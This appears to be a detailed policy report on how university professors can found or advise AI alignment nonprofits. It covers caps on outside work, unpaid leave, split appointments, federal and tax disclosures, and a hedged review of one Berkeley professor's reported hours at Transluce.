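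A professor at UC San Diego doesn't need an exception for a grant to her nonprofit if a staff scientist leads the project, the proposal names her only as chief executive, and she does no work on the project, gives it no support and draws no salary from it. Those conditions may be hard to meet in a small organisation where the chief executive supervises every project. The rule is less clear for general donations that cover rent and salaries, because the 1994 text refers to "proposals for extramural support" and doesn't say whether a request for a donation to another organisation counts. A professor would be wise to ask before making such a request.

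If the university and the nonprofit both want to take part, they can divide the grant. The nonprofit can apply as the main recipient and pay the university under a subcontract for the part of the project that the professor directs as a university employee. The subcontract must cover all the resources needed for that part. This takes more administration than a single grant, and the university can still charge overhead on its part, but it lets the nonprofit pay its own researchers directly.

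The university's manual also requires the head of a funded project to take a significant personal part in it, "however prestigious that person may be", so a professor can't just lend her name to a grant. A professor who spends most of her research time at a nonprofit may therefore have trouble leading several university grants, even if every proposal goes through the correct office.

Some universities make exceptions for research nonprofits. UCLA has a streamlined exception process for professors affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private nonprofit that many university economists work with. Boston University lets professors lead projects at the NBER and other US research organisations without prior approval, as long as the organisation poses no conflict with the university. An alignment nonprofit might qualify for Boston University's exemption, but only if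 it is based in the US.

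## Unpaid leave and split appointments

A professor who wants to run a nonprofit may be able to take unpaid leave, or work part-time at the university for a few years, instead of resigning. At the University of California, the 39-day cap does not apply during unpaid leave, but UC Merced still expects professors on leave to disclose outside work, get prior approval and file yearly reports. A professor who takes leave to be a nonprofit's chief executive therefore needs approval for both the leave and the Category I role.

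### Leave at the University of California

The University of California's *Leaves of Absence/Other Leaves Without Pay* (APM-759) governs unpaid leave for any "good cause" that has no policy of its own. Its list of examples puts service to a nonprofit first, ahead of entrepreneurship, visiting appointments and professional development. The draft sent to the Academic Senate in 2021 listed entrepreneurship first. Horwitz (2022), writing for the Senate in *Proposed Revisions to APM 759, Leaves of Absence/Other Leaves Without Pay*, objected that this order seemed to give business ventures priority over more traditional academic activities.

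Under the list, a nonprofit's founder has a recognised reason to ask for leave, but no right to it. The chancellor may approve leave for work at an outside organisation if the purpose of the leave will "enhance the academic appointee's contributions to the University" afterwards. Benefit to society is not enough by itself. A founder could argue that she will return with experience of larger experiments than her department can afford, new material for her courses and software that her students can use. Because the benefit must come after she returns, a professor who has already decided to stay at the nonprofit will struggle to meet this condition.

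Leave lasts at most a year and generally ends by 30 June, so a founder whose leave starts in January would usually need to renew it after six months. Even after the leave ends, an academic-year professor who takes no summer salary can keep working at the nonprofit until the autumn term.

The chancellor can renew the leave by up to a year at a time if this is in the university's interests, "but not indefinitely". Horwitz called that phrase too vague. A faculty committee at UC Davis pointed out that it would allow even a 20-year leave, and suggested a normal limit of three years. One Berkeley committee, worried about absences of more than a year or two, wanted each campus to set its own maximum. The university kept the phrase and added no number, but its letter issuing the revised policy required campuses to weigh how a longer leave would affect the department's teaching, research and service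 (University of California, 2022). A founder therefore can't know in advance how many renewals she will get. Her chances may also depend on who chairs the department. A committee at UC Merced worried that a chair might feel obliged to approve renewals for a more senior colleague.

Leave of more than a year normally requires tenure or "security of employment", a similar status for teaching faculty. An assistant professor can get it only in exceptional cases, when the department is certain it wants her back. Even then, nobody may promise her the university will keep or promote her beyond the normal period for her rank.

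Leave might also make it easier to raise money for the nonprofit. The University of California's rule on grant proposals might not apply to a professor on full leave who draws no university salary and uses no university facilities. But she remains a university employee under APM-759, so she would be wise to get the campus's interpretation in writing before she signs a proposal.

### Leave designed for start-ups

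The University of Chicago offers "entrepreneurial leave" to professors who want to work full-time for "a company or not-for-profit entity", whether new or established. The professor has to explain what she will do, who will pay her salary and benefits, what will happen to her grants, and how the leave will benefit her and the university. The request goes to the department chair, the dean and an associate provost. Leave normally lasts a year, and the university can extend it if it was satisfied with the first year. The policy sets no maximum length for the leave and doesn't require tenure, so it suits the founder of an alignment nonprofit well.

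UC San Francisco (UCSF), a health-sciences campus, defines entrepreneurship much more narrowly. UCSF's *APM 759 Revisions* (2024), which covers faculty in its health-sciences pay plan, generally limits entrepreneurship leave to work at a company that licenses and commercialises the university's inventions. Professors may not use it to try out working in industry before resigning. They must take full leave from the university, even if the company employs them only part-time. UCSF lifts the time limits only for work the leave covers, so a founder who also consulted would still have to count the consulting hours.

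A founder whose nonprofit publishes its methods and gives away its software has no invention to license. UCSF's licensing condition is a general preference, and its guidance also mentions "similar activities", but she would still be asking for an exception. She would do better to apply on the ground of nonprofit service, which the guidance lists as a separate reason for leave, because the licensing condition would not apply.

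A nonprofit founder would still have to show how the university benefits from her leave, which is harder without a product. She has to persuade administrators that her research and teaching will improve enough to justify a year's absence, whereas a start-up founder can point to licence fees and to university research that reaches patients. However, a nonprofit creates fewer financial conflicts for the university to manage.

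UCSF's *Instructions for APM 759 LWOP Requests* (2024) advise professors to allow six to 12 months for all the approvals, which must be in place before the leave begins. That wait could also be a problem for a nonprofit that wins a grant in March and wants its director by the summer.

Few alignment researchers work in health sciences, and UCSF's guidance does not bind other campuses. In its comments on the 2021 draft, Berkeley's Senate reported that faculty and administrators there intended to write their own campus policy. Campuses can also become less willing to hold posts open. Members of the UC Riverside Academic Senate (2025) objected to a proposed change in how the campus retains faculty, fearing that it would rule out even a year's unpaid leave for a colleague recruited by another institution.

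### Part-time leave and split appointments

A research director may need only two or three days a week at the nonprofit. A split appointment lets her work there on those days while the university pays her for the others. Morrisett, Patel and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research*, found that such arrangements were growing in fields such as AI. In interviews, they heard of professors who had moved from one day a week at a company to half the week, or even four days. Many of these arrangements had no end date, partly because companies had computing resources that universities could not match.

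One of the best-known schemes is an exception to the University of Washington's ordinary leave rules. The university's *Leave without pay*, updated in June 2026, limits professors on nine-month appointments to six consecutive quarters of unpaid leave, or two academic years. Those on 12-month appointments can take eight quarters. After that, a professor is expected to return for a full academic year before asking for more. Professors can take leave part-time, but any leave within a quarter counts as a whole quarter, so a professor on 20% leave reaches the limit as quickly as one on full leave.

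Washington's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering lets its professors continue for longer. UIDP's *The Evolution and Impact of Joint Faculty Employment in University-Industry Collaborations* (2024), from a membership body for universities and companies, describes how this works. The ordinary rules cover the first two years. The professor can then apply for one of several options, subject to yearly review:

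- Leave of up to 33% has no time limit. It gives the outside organisation about one and two-thirds days a week.
- Leave of up to 50% can last up to four years. The professor must then either reduce it to 33% or resign half of her university post and keep the other half indefinitely.

UIDP's account is unclear on whether the four years include the first two, so half-time leave could end after either four years or six. Resigning half the post is permanent, but at the University of Washington (2025) a professor who does so keeps her vote in faculty decisions and stays eligible for benefits. The university does not allow a permanent reduction below 50%.

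By January 2024, 19 of the school's 75 tenure-track professors held joint employment with companies such as Google Cloud, Meta and NVIDIA. Ed Lazowska, a professor and former head of the school, told UIDP that "having half a faculty member is better than having zero". He reported no significant problems, though his own school runs the scheme. The school created the exception with Seattle's software companies in mind, and UIDP gives no example of a professor who used it to work at a nonprofit. The university's general leave page does not describe the exception, but it does allow requests beyond the normal limit with advance approval.

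In May 2025, the University of Texas at Austin introduced *External Appointments for Tenured Faculty*, which lets tenured professors in any field reduce their post to between 20% and 80% of full-time and spend the rest of the week in an outside job. They must have worked at the university for three years, with satisfactory reviews each year. The university approves up to two years at a time, and the maximum total depends on how much of the post a professor keeps. A professor who reaches the maximum must return full-time for two years, permanently reduce her post, resign, or ask to move to a non-tenured professional track.

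The provost's office presents the scheme as a way to work in industry, but UT Austin's *External Employment Guidelines for Tenured Faculty* refer to "an outside organization or institution", which would cover an alignment nonprofit. So a founder at Austin can choose between consulting for up to 20% of her time, a split appointment and full unpaid leave.

The Computing Research Association (2025) recommends several of the same features for professors who split their time between a university and a company, including written duties, regular reviews and possibly a restriction to tenured faculty. Under that restriction, an assistant professor who founds a nonprofit could not have a split appointment and would be left with ordinary consulting, a short leave or resignation.

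APM-759 does not mention part-time leave, and UCSF does not allow it. A University of California professor could instead ask for a smaller appointment. A 50% appointment leaves up to three days a week for outside work.

A part-time professor also needs to settle who owns her work. UW CoMotion, the University of Washington's commercialisation office, warns in *Aligning your UW role with your startup founder role* that intellectual-property clauses in outside contracts are often broad enough to cover university research by mistake. Such a clause could be a serious problem for an alignment researcher who writes similar code in both jobs. Like California, Washington approves leave and outside work through separate processes.

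### A founder's first three years

Suppose a tenured professor on a nine-month appointment founds an alignment nonprofit and wants to work there starting in the summer of 2027. The table shows how long each arrangement could last if the university approved every request.

| Arrangement | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | 2029–30 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, unpaid leave | full leave | first renewal | second renewal | no fixed number of years, but not indefinite |
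| University of Chicago, entrepreneurial leave | full leave | extension | further extension | no stated maximum |
| University of Washington, ordinary leave | full leave | full leave | back full-time | six consecutive quarters |
| University of Washington, computer science | full leave | full leave | 33% or 50% leave | none at 33%; four years at 50% |
| UT Austin, split appointment | 20–80% university post | same | same, if still eligible | two years at a time, up to a maximum total |

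At Washington, the two years of leave run from September 2027 to June 2029. With the summers before, between and after, she could spend 27 months at the nonprofit. If she started in the spring quarter instead, her six quarters of leave would end after about 24 months.

Under Washington's ordinary rules, the nonprofit would need a new full-time chief executive by September 2029, though a computer scientist could stay on as a half-time research director. At the University of California, the founder might still be on full leave in 2030, but she would have had to request a renewal each year, and her Category I approval may need renewing as well. A board that signs a three-year lease or accepts a three-year grant should therefore have someone ready to take over at the end of any of those years.

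### Teaching cover

When a University of California professor goes on leave, the department can hire a temporary replacement. The chair must tell the replacement in writing that the job lasts only as long as the leave. A Berkeley committee warned that replacement costs can drain a department's budget, even though the professor gives up their salary. Colleagues may also have to take on more teaching, committee work and mentoring, which is hardest in small departments. The department can't fill the post permanently during the leave, and Horwitz warned that extended leaves could tie up a position for years.

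The hard part of part-time leave is deciding which duties remain. According to the University of Washington's *Faculty Leave* (2024), one engineering department there generally reduces teaching, research and service in proportion to the leave. A tenure-track professor on 50% leave for an academic year teaches one full course, leads one student research group and does half the usual committee work. On 80% leave, she teaches no regular course but still supervises independent studies and takes part in doctoral examinations and other milestones. She can't drop teaching and keep only her research unless other funds, such as a grant, cover her whole salary. This rule prevents a founder from using leave to avoid the least appealing duties.

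### Doctoral students

Leave is harder on doctoral students than on undergraduates, who can take a course with someone else. If a doctorate takes five or six years, a student starting her second year when the founder leaves in 2027 could spend most of her remaining time without her adviser.

Universities have different rules for supervising students when a professor takes leave or works outside the university. Chicago asks a professor on entrepreneurial leave to make suitable arrangements with her chair or dean, but expects professors on ordinary research leave to keep advising as usual. UCSF requires another professor to take over supervision completely, and bars the absent professor's students from joining the outside work while they are still at the university. The Allen School assigns an extra faculty adviser to students who work with a professor in her outside job. At UT Austin, the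 professor writes a mentoring plan that her current students and postdoctoral researchers must sign. This ensures that they know about the plan, but they may not feel free to refuse.

UCSF's approach gives the student a supervisor with the time and authority to help, but she loses the expert she came to work with. That is a reasonable trade for a student with four years left but a poor one for a student three months from finishing her thesis, who may get more help from a few hours a month with her original adviser than from a new one.

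A nonprofit could offer one of its own researchers as a co-supervisor. Morrisett and colleagues saw advantages in similar arrangements with companies, but warned that the outside mentor might not be qualified to supervise a doctorate or might not put the student's interests first. A nonprofit's researcher facing a deadline might also fail to put the student first.

UC Merced's Graduate Council asked the university to allow extensions of leave beyond a year only with safeguards for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The final policy, APM-759, has no specific rule on supervision, only a general duty to consider the effect on the department.

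A professor's unpaid leave may also affect her students' funding. UCSF does not normally let professors administer grants while on unpaid leave. The professor must ask the funder either to postpone the project or to accept a new leader, who may control the money that pays the professor's students.

### Tenure and promotion

A tenured founder keeps her tenure during approved leave, but her reviews for pay and promotion may suffer. Members of UC San Diego's personnel committee said they found it hard to assess professors who had done research elsewhere while on leave. Horwitz asked the university to address how such work should count, but APM-759 has no rule on this. Before taking leave, a founder would be wise to agree with her chair on whether the nonprofit's technical reports will count as research.

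Unpaid leave is riskier for an assistant professor, who has limited time to earn tenure. At the University of California, the limit is eight years of service, and unpaid leave counts towards it unless the chancellor makes an exception. UCSF generally refuses such exceptions for entrepreneurship leave. If an assistant professor there did obtain three years of leave, she would have only five years at the university to build her case for tenure. Washington generally does not allow personal leave in the year of a tenure review, though earlier leave may change the date of the review.

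## What must be disclosed, and to whom

A professor with a role at an alignment nonprofit may have to disclose it to her university, the agencies that fund her research and the readers of her papers. The nonprofit may also have to list her in its public tax return. Each disclosure covers a different part of the work, so the same role can look much larger in one than in another.

### The yearly report to the university

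University of California professors with appointments of at least 50% must file a report of their Category I and II activities every year, even if they have no such activities. The report covers paid and unpaid work, including summer work that doesn't count toward the 39-day cap. Professors on leave or sabbatical must also file. At UCLA, the deadline for the year from July 2024 to June 2025 was 30 September 2025. A professor who joined a nonprofit's board in early July 2024 could therefore wait almost 15 months to report it, but she would have needed advance approval for an executive post.

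Professors list their activities and hours in UC OATS. The draft policy in the University of California's *Second Systemwide Review of Proposed Revisions to Academic Personnel Manual Section 025* (2022) also has them attest that they have followed the rules. UC Merced's *Overview of APM* (2024) recommends asking professors to upload the contract or agreement behind a Category I request. The university may therefore know more about a professor's duties and pay at a nonprofit than the nonprofit publishes.

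UC OATS requires a campus login, so members of the public can't look up these reports there. They can request the reports under the California Public Records Act, which covers the University of California. But the act exempts personnel files if releasing them would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy, so a campus might withhold or redact a report. Private universities such as Stanford are not subject to the act.

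Professors report financial interests separately from outside activities. At UCLA these interests include equity, income and travel related to externally funded research, so a salary from a nonprofit could belong in both disclosures.

### How an audit of foreign influence changed APM-025

The July 2024 revision of APM-025 grew out of an audit of foreign influence that the University of California published in February 2021. Federal agencies worried that foreign governments were trying to influence and exploit American research, and the university wanted to protect its federal funding. The auditors recommended applying the policy to all academic staff named as key personnel on the university's grant proposals, whatever the size of their appointments. They also asked the university to consider requiring prior approval for every foreign activity, which would have included giving a Canadian nonprofit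 an hour's advice.

The first consultation ended in March 2022 with little support for the changes. According to the University of California's letter on the final policy, reviewers expected them to damage research and international collaboration, undermine academic freedom and create a heavy administrative burden. They also thought the draft confused conflict of interest with conflict of commitment. The university narrowed the proposals, held a second consultation that autumn, and narrowed them again.

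The final policy requires approval for honorary and visiting appointments and for applying to or joining a foreign government's programme for recruiting scientists, but not for every foreign activity. The university described both requirements as clarifications of existing rules.

A rule added to APM-025 counts in-kind support, meaning help other than money, as compensation. For example, if a nonprofit lends a professor an engineer in return for her work on a joint project, she should report the engineer's time and give a reasonable estimate if its value is hard to determine.

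APM-025 now also requires professors to follow federal disclosure rules when they take part in federally funded research. UC Santa Cruz's *APM 025* (2024) applies this requirement regardless of appointment percentage. A professor on a 40% appointment can therefore be exempt from the yearly report but still have to disclose a nonprofit role to a federal agency. That disclosure goes to the campus's Office of Research. UCLA warns that professors may have to report even university-approved activities to funders.

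### Disclosure to federal funders

The guidance for National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), a 2021 order on protecting federally funded research from foreign interference, defines conflict of commitment more broadly than APM-025 does. The US National Science Foundation's *Definitions* (2023) applies the term to anyone who "accepts or incurs conflicting obligations between or among multiple employers or other entities". These can include obligations of time and obligations to share information improperly or to withhold it from an employer or research agency. A nonprofit's confidentiality agreement could therefore create a conflict under the federal definition even if the work took only an hour a month.

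Federal agencies apply this idea differently. COGR, an association of research universities, says each agency handles the rules on conflict of commitment separately. The two considered here are NSF, which funds much of American academic computer science, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research.

As of December 2026, NSF's rules are set out in the May 2024 edition of its grant guide and two supplements. A replacement, the Guidance on Financial Assistance, is due to take effect in early 2027 (NSF, 2026). *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) described the draft as an overhaul that would reorganise the guide's 26 chapters by topic. NSF has since dropped some of its most controversial proposed changes, but *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reported continued calls for it to revise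 its research-security policies. Each edition applies to grant proposals submitted while it is in force, so a professor applying in 2027 will need to check which one governs hers.

NIH has required the government's common disclosure forms since 8 May 2026, as Harvard Medical School's *Biographical Sketch, Current & Pending (Other) Support, and NIH Biographical Sketch Supplement* explains. NIH's rules could tighten further, since *Research Security*, an October 2026 report by the US government's audit office (GAO), calls for stronger management of foreign interference risks there.

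NSF collects the information with the proposal. NIH asks for details of other support later, when it is considering funding the application. Both require it from senior or key personnel, meaning people who contribute substantially to the project. This group typically does not include graduate students. A professor whose research money comes entirely from private foundations does not file either agency's forms.

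#### Unpaid roles

NSF (2024) requires applicants to list their academic, professional and institutional appointments and positions in a biographical sketch, "whether or not remuneration is received", including part-time and voluntary ones. A position counts if the organisation conferred it formally, for instance by an appointment letter. NSF's examples include chief executive as an institutional position and board service as a professional one.

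NSF's definition of professional positions excludes activities outside a person's expertise and service at "purely charitable" organisations. It is unclear how this applies to an alignment nonprofit, which may legally be a charity. But the exclusion seems aimed at roles such as helping to run a food bank. An AI researcher on the board of an alignment nonprofit is there partly for her expertise, so it is safer to list the role.

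An adviser without a formal title may still have to report the work as consulting. The common form, as set out in NIH's *Current and Pending (Other) Support Common Form*, requires disclosure in any of these cases:

- The consulting includes research.
- It does not include research but is related to the professor's own research, and may affect her funding, her time commitments or scientific integrity.
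- The contract requires her to conceal financial or other ties to the organisation.

The second case leaves a lot to judgement. Columbia University's *Guidance for consulting disclosure in Current and Pending (Other) Support* (2026) treats most consulting as likely to be related to a professor's research. But it doesn't require professors to list non-research consulting that pays $5,000 or less in 12 months, provided the work complies with Columbia's limits on outside work. Most unpaid advisers there could therefore leave out their advisory work, though professors who are unsure should disclose it.

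A professor's agreement with an alignment nonprofit could raise the issue of concealment if the nonprofit tests unreleased models. Columbia does not treat a standard clause protecting proprietary information as concealment, but a clause that bars the professor from revealing that she works with the nonprofit would require disclosure, even if she does no research for it.

#### Donated computing and staff

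Applicants must also list "other support", which includes resources that help their research without passing through the university. Computing time, data, office space and staff can all qualify. The common form requires disclosure of in-kind support only if it is worth at least $5,000 and involves a commitment of the researcher's time.

Donated computing reaches that value quickly. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per graphics processor, $5,000 buys 2,500 hours, enough to run eight processors for 13 days. If the computing is for the project the professor is proposing, NSF wants it listed in the facilities and equipment section. If it is for another project and takes up her time, she lists it as other support.

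A true gift is exempt from disclosure, and NSF's examples of gifts include equipment time. So a professor doesn't have to report computing credits from a nonprofit that expects nothing back. If the nonprofit gives her the credits on the understanding that she will run its experiments, they are in-kind support. Since the difference depends on what both sides expected, a short letter written at the time would help show which it was.

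The University of California's letter on the revised policy gives no equivalent of NSF's $5,000 minimum, so $3,000 of computing received in exchange for work could count as compensation under APM-025 but not be reportable to NSF.

If a nonprofit pays a doctoral student's stipend, the professor may have to disclose the student's work as a resource. If the nonprofit pays for the professor's own travel, she must disclose trips on which she does research, but she does not have to disclose trips to a conference or workshop.

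The University of Washington's NIH guidance counts resources from a formal joint appointment as institutional support, which professors don't have to disclose to NIH. The university gives Seattle Children's, a hospital, as one example of a joint appointment. Professors must list other outside office or laboratory space if it supports their research. An alignment nonprofit would presumably need a similar formal agreement with the university for its resources to be exempt.

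#### Why effort cannot exceed 100%

Agencies measure time in person-months, each equal to a month of full-time work. NIH's *Just-in-Time Procedures* limits each person's commitments to 12 person-months a year, whether or not the grants pay any of their salary. The purpose is to check that people can do all the work they have promised.

A professor who has committed four months to an NIH project, two to an NSF project and seven to unpaid research at a nonprofit has promised 13 months. The limit is 12, even if she works longer weeks, so she must cut something. She can't list the nonprofit project at zero just because it is unpaid. Utah Valley University's guidance on NSF forms requires a number above zero for any project on which a person spends effort, even without salary.

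In a 260-day working year, the 39 days of outside work that the University of California allows equal 1.8 person-months. An academic-year professor with a free summer has 104 days available, or 4.8 person-months. If she spent all of them on the nonprofit's research, she would have 7.2 months left for everything else, including teaching. NIH bases effort on a person's appointment as the institution defines it, so she should ask her grants office how to count summers and outside work.

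NIH also looks for scientific overlap, which occurs when two funders support substantially the same research. This is a particular risk for a professor who works on the same problem at the university and the nonprofit. If a donor has already paid the nonprofit for a study, the professor can't accept an NIH grant to do it again at the university.

#### Changes after an award

NSF grantees must report new support in their project reports, and must correct their earlier disclosures if they left out something they had when they applied. NSF's list of post-award disclosures does not include new appointments as such. A professor who joins an American nonprofit's board a month after winning a grant might therefore not have to tell NSF until her next proposal, unless the role brings her research support.

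### Advising a nonprofit in Canada or Britain

A University of California professor with an NSF grant might spend two hours a month advising an alignment nonprofit in Montreal, without pay or a formal title. The university would count this as consulting, a Category II activity, and the 24 hours a year would use three of her 39 days. She would not need prior approval, because the university rejected the auditors' idea of requiring it for all foreign activities. She would probably have no position to list in her biographical sketch, and under Columbia's reading of the consulting rule she would not need to list the advice elsewhere either.

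If the nonprofit makes her a visiting researcher, she will probably need approval before accepting. NSF would also expect her to list the title in her biographical sketch, even if the position is unpaid. Any research she does there belongs under other support, with an estimate of her time. If the nonprofit provides $20,000 of computing for a joint experiment, she must report it to the university as compensation and to NSF as a resource.

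NIH asks for more paperwork. According to its guidance, as reproduced by the University of Pennsylvania, a professor's foreign appointment belongs in her biographical sketch even if it is unrelated to the NIH project. If it is related to her research, she must also list it under other support, and her university must submit a copy of the contract, with a translation if it is not in English, as might be the case for a nonprofit in Quebec.

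The same rules would apply to a nonprofit in London. NSF names China, North Korea, Russia and Iran as countries of concern, but not Canada or Britain, though the State Department can add others. Federal law bans grant applicants from "malign" recruitment programmes, which are mostly linked to the named countries. But she must disclose taking part in programmes sponsored by any foreign government. If the nonprofit offered to nominate her for a British government scheme to attract foreign scientists, she would need the university's approval before applying.

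### What a nonprofit's tax return shows

Form 990 is the yearly public tax return of most US nonprofits. It lists every officer, director and trustee, paid or not, with their estimated average weekly hours. It also gives their pay from the nonprofit and related organisations, and an estimate of benefits such as retirement contributions. The top manager counts as an officer whatever their title, so a professor who runs a nonprofit should appear on its return.

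The form may leave out people in other roles. It lists employees who are not officers or directors only if they have large responsibilities and high pay, or are among the five highest-paid remaining employees earning over $100,000. It may not list an unpaid adviser, or a part-time research director who earns $60,000 and is not an officer. It lists paid consultants only if they are among the five highest-paid contractors and are paid over $100,000.

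The return generally does not show what the university pays a professor, when in the year she worked for the nonprofit, or whether she was on leave. The nonprofit estimates her weekly hours and does not attach timesheets. An average of 20 hours a week could mean half-time work all year or full-time work for six months. The pay figures cover the calendar year that ends within the nonprofit's financial year, so if the financial year ends in June, pay and spending cover different periods.

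Returns also appear late. A nonprofit whose financial year ends in December has until the following May to file, and can extend that to November. Work that began in January 2025 might not appear in a return until November 2026. Nonprofits that normally take in no more than $50,000 a year can file a short notice with no pay figures. A project that operates under another charity, known as a fiscal sponsor, does not file its own return.

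Foreign nonprofits usually don't file Form 990 unless they have US tax-exempt status. Registered Canadian charities file a public return that gives salary bands for their ten best-paid positions but not who holds them. Larger British charities publish accounts that show how many employees earn over £60,000. A professor's pay may be impossible to identify from either document.

### Affiliations and interests in papers

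The affiliation under an author's name usually identifies the institution where they did the work. A professor might list only the university on a paper by her doctoral students, only the nonprofit on a technical report by its staff, and both on a joint project. Someone who reads just one of these papers could easily misjudge how much she does for either organisation. NSF's definition of academic appointments refers to affiliations on indexed publications, so a professor who signs a paper as a nonprofit's visiting scholar should list that position in her biographical sketch.

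An interest statement is meant to help readers judge possible bias, and the rules for it depend on where the paper appears. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks authors to declare funding for the work and related financial activities outside it. An unpaid director of a nonprofit might have nothing to declare under that wording, even if her paper recommends the nonprofit's software. The disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors would cover her role, since it includes leadership roles held in the past three years, "paid or unpaid". Many papers posted online before peer review have no interest statement.

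Neither the affiliation nor the interest statement shows how much time a professor spends working for a nonprofit. A professor who lists one on a paper could be its full-time director or a visitor who spent a week there.

### Why accurate records can disagree

Take a University of California professor on an academic-year appointment who is an officer and research director of an American alignment nonprofit. She works there for eight hours a week during the 39-week academic year, takes no summer salary, and works there for 40 hours a week during the 13-week summer. That makes 832 hours a year, and she spends half of them on research and half on management. Each record could accurately describe her work as follows:

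| Record | What it might show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly report to the university | 832 hours of outside work | how the nonprofit funds the work |
| Federal list of other support | 2.4 person-months of research | the time she spends on management |
| Form 990 | an average of 16 hours a week | that most of the hours fall in summer |
| A joint paper | affiliations with both organisations | all hours and pay |

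Only 312 of her hours count toward the university's cap of one day a week, which puts her exactly at the limit. The 16 hours a week on the tax return could suggest that she had worked twice as much as the university allows.

Different reporting periods can widen the gap. If she started in July 2026, the university's report for 2026–27 would cover her whole first year, but the nonprofit's return for calendar 2026 would cover only the first half. Averaging 40 hours a week over a full year would be harder to reconcile with full-time paid service at the university, but she might have been on unpaid leave or have had written approval to exceed the cap.

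## Steinhardt, Bengio and Murfet compared

Transluce's first tax return lists Jacob Steinhardt as working there 40 hours a week in 2024, when he was also a professor at Berkeley. For Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Murfet, the public evidence is mostly titles and dates. Steinhardt's position raises more specific questions mainly because US law requires nonprofits to publish their officers' hours. This difference in evidence doesn't show that he spends more time on Transluce than Bengio does on LawZero.

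### Jacob Steinhardt

Steinhardt was an assistant professor at Berkeley in 2023, when he became an early career fellow of AI2050, a Schmidt Sciences programme that funds AI research. Transluce's first tax year began on 29 May 2024. By 26 April 2025, the Singapore Conference on AI had listed him as Transluce's chief executive and an associate professor in Berkeley's statistics and computer science departments.

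These biographies are weak evidence of his appointment on a particular date. MATS still has one in which he calls himself an assistant professor. His rank matters because associate professors at the University of California normally have tenure, which makes a long unpaid leave much easier to get.

#### The 2024 tax return

Transluce paid Steinhardt $162,500 between 29 May and 31 December 2024 and reported $6,292 in other compensation, according to its Form 990 on Siviq, a website that republishes data from nonprofits' tax returns. If it paid him evenly over the period, his salary was equivalent to about $273,000 a year. He averaged 40 hours a week, as did Sarah Schwettmann, the co-founder and chief scientist. The two other directors averaged three hours and one hour.

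Siviq has no other Transluce return. The deadline for the 2025 return, with an extension, was November 2026, so newer figures may take a while to appear there. The 40-hour figure covers only Transluce's first seven months.

Transluce also answered "no" to the form's question about whether any unrelated organisation had paid its officers or directors for their services to Transluce. According to that answer, Berkeley was not paying Steinhardt to run the nonprofit. The question does not cover pay for his university work, so his professor's salary could have continued, shrunk or stopped.

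#### Forty hours a week and the 39-day cap

The return covers 31 weeks, so an average of 40 hours a week comes to 1,240 hours, or 155 eight-hour days. Many of those days would not count towards APM-025's 39-day cap if Steinhardt had a nine-month appointment and took no summer salary.

If his university service resumed on 21 August, 12 of the 31 weeks would fall in the summer and 19 after it. At a steady 40 hours a week, he would do 95 days of outside work in those 19 weeks, more than twice the allowance for the whole academic year.

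Working uneven hours would not have made up the difference. If he had worked 40 hours a week all summer and then used all 39 outside days before the end of December, he would have averaged about 25.5 hours a week. To average 40 hours within the cap, he would have needed to work about 77 hours a week all summer, and he would have had no outside days left for the spring.

Several ordinary arrangements could explain the figure:

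- He may have been on unpaid leave, during which the cap does not apply.
- He may have had an appointment below 50%, which is exempt from the time limits.
- Berkeley may have given him written approval to exceed the cap.
- Transluce may have entered 40 hours as a standard figure for a full-time officer. It gave the same round number for Schwettmann, and the form asks only for an estimate.

A 50% appointment would allow him an average of only about 33 hours a week over the period, assuming he worked 40-hour weeks in the summer and used his whole year's allowance of university time by December.

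Research that served both Berkeley and Transluce is also unlikely to explain the difference. Transluce attributed 46% of its officers' and directors' pay to its programmes, 40% to management and 14% to fundraising. If Steinhardt's time followed the same split, he spent nearly 22 hours a week on management and fundraising. Over 19 weeks that comes to 52 days, which exceeds the cap even without counting research. As chief executive, he probably spent more than 40% of his time on management.

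The public evidence does not show which arrangement applied or establish that he broke a rule. LawZero describes him as running a research group at Berkeley, but he could still have been on leave, since a professor on leave may go on advising students. The University of California publishes its employees' yearly pay, which could narrow the possibilities. A sharp fall in his regular pay would suggest leave or a smaller appointment, although it could not show whether Berkeley had approved extra days.

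If he did take unpaid leave from July 2024, it would normally have needed renewal in the summers of 2025 and 2026. So even if the leave explains the 2024 figure, it might have ended by now.

Some professors make their leave public. LawAI's *Prof Alan Z. Rozenshtein* lists the University of Minnesota professor as a senior research affiliate of that nonprofit, a member of technical staff at the AI company Anthropic, and an associate professor of law "(on leave)". His usual university duties have probably stopped or shrunk, but the page doesn't say when the leave began or whether it is full-time. Many biographies don't mention leave at all, so the lack of a similar label for Steinhardt is not evidence that he was working full-time at Berkeley.

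#### What Berkeley's rules would require

As chief executive, Steinhardt holds a Category I role, so he would normally have needed Berkeley's approval before starting. He would also need permission to involve any Berkeley student he supervises. Berkeley does not routinely publish such decisions or any conditions attached to them.

Steinhardt's two jobs are close in subject. His AI2050 project at Berkeley was to build AI systems that help people understand other AI systems. Transluce describes its work in its tax return as building open-source, AI-driven tools "to understand and analyze AI systems". The overlap may help the research, because a method developed in one place could be useful in the other, but it also makes the two jobs harder to keep separate.

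In 2024, Transluce had seven employees and spent about $483,000 on information technology and $129,000 on premises. This spending makes it less likely that the nonprofit depended on Berkeley's computers and offices, but its staff may still have used them.

The University of California's rule on grant proposals could also affect Steinhardt. Transluce received $6.87 million in contributions in its first tax year, none of it from government grants. If he was a paid Berkeley employee and a donor asked for a research proposal with him as a lead researcher, he might have needed an exception to submit it through Transluce. The public version of Transluce's tax return omits the donors' names, so readers can't look up the terms of their grants.

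Transluce reported no income from services in 2024, so no AI company was paying it to evaluate a model, which rules out one possible conflict of interest. Transluce also requires directors and officers to file a yearly conflict-of-interest statement, and bars anyone with a conflict from the board's discussion of the transaction in question. This policy protects the nonprofit's decisions but does not limit the hours its chief executive spends away from the university.

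#### Other outside roles

Steinhardt also appears on LawZero's *Team* page, after the board and the advisory council. He is listed among outside researchers, including the chief executive of METR, the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and professors from Stanford and Toronto. Each entry gives the person's main job elsewhere. His place in this group suggests that he advises LawZero, but it doesn't establish a formal title, pay or hours.

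Any advice Steinhardt gave LawZero would count towards the same cap as his work at Transluce, though a few hours a year would add little to the total.

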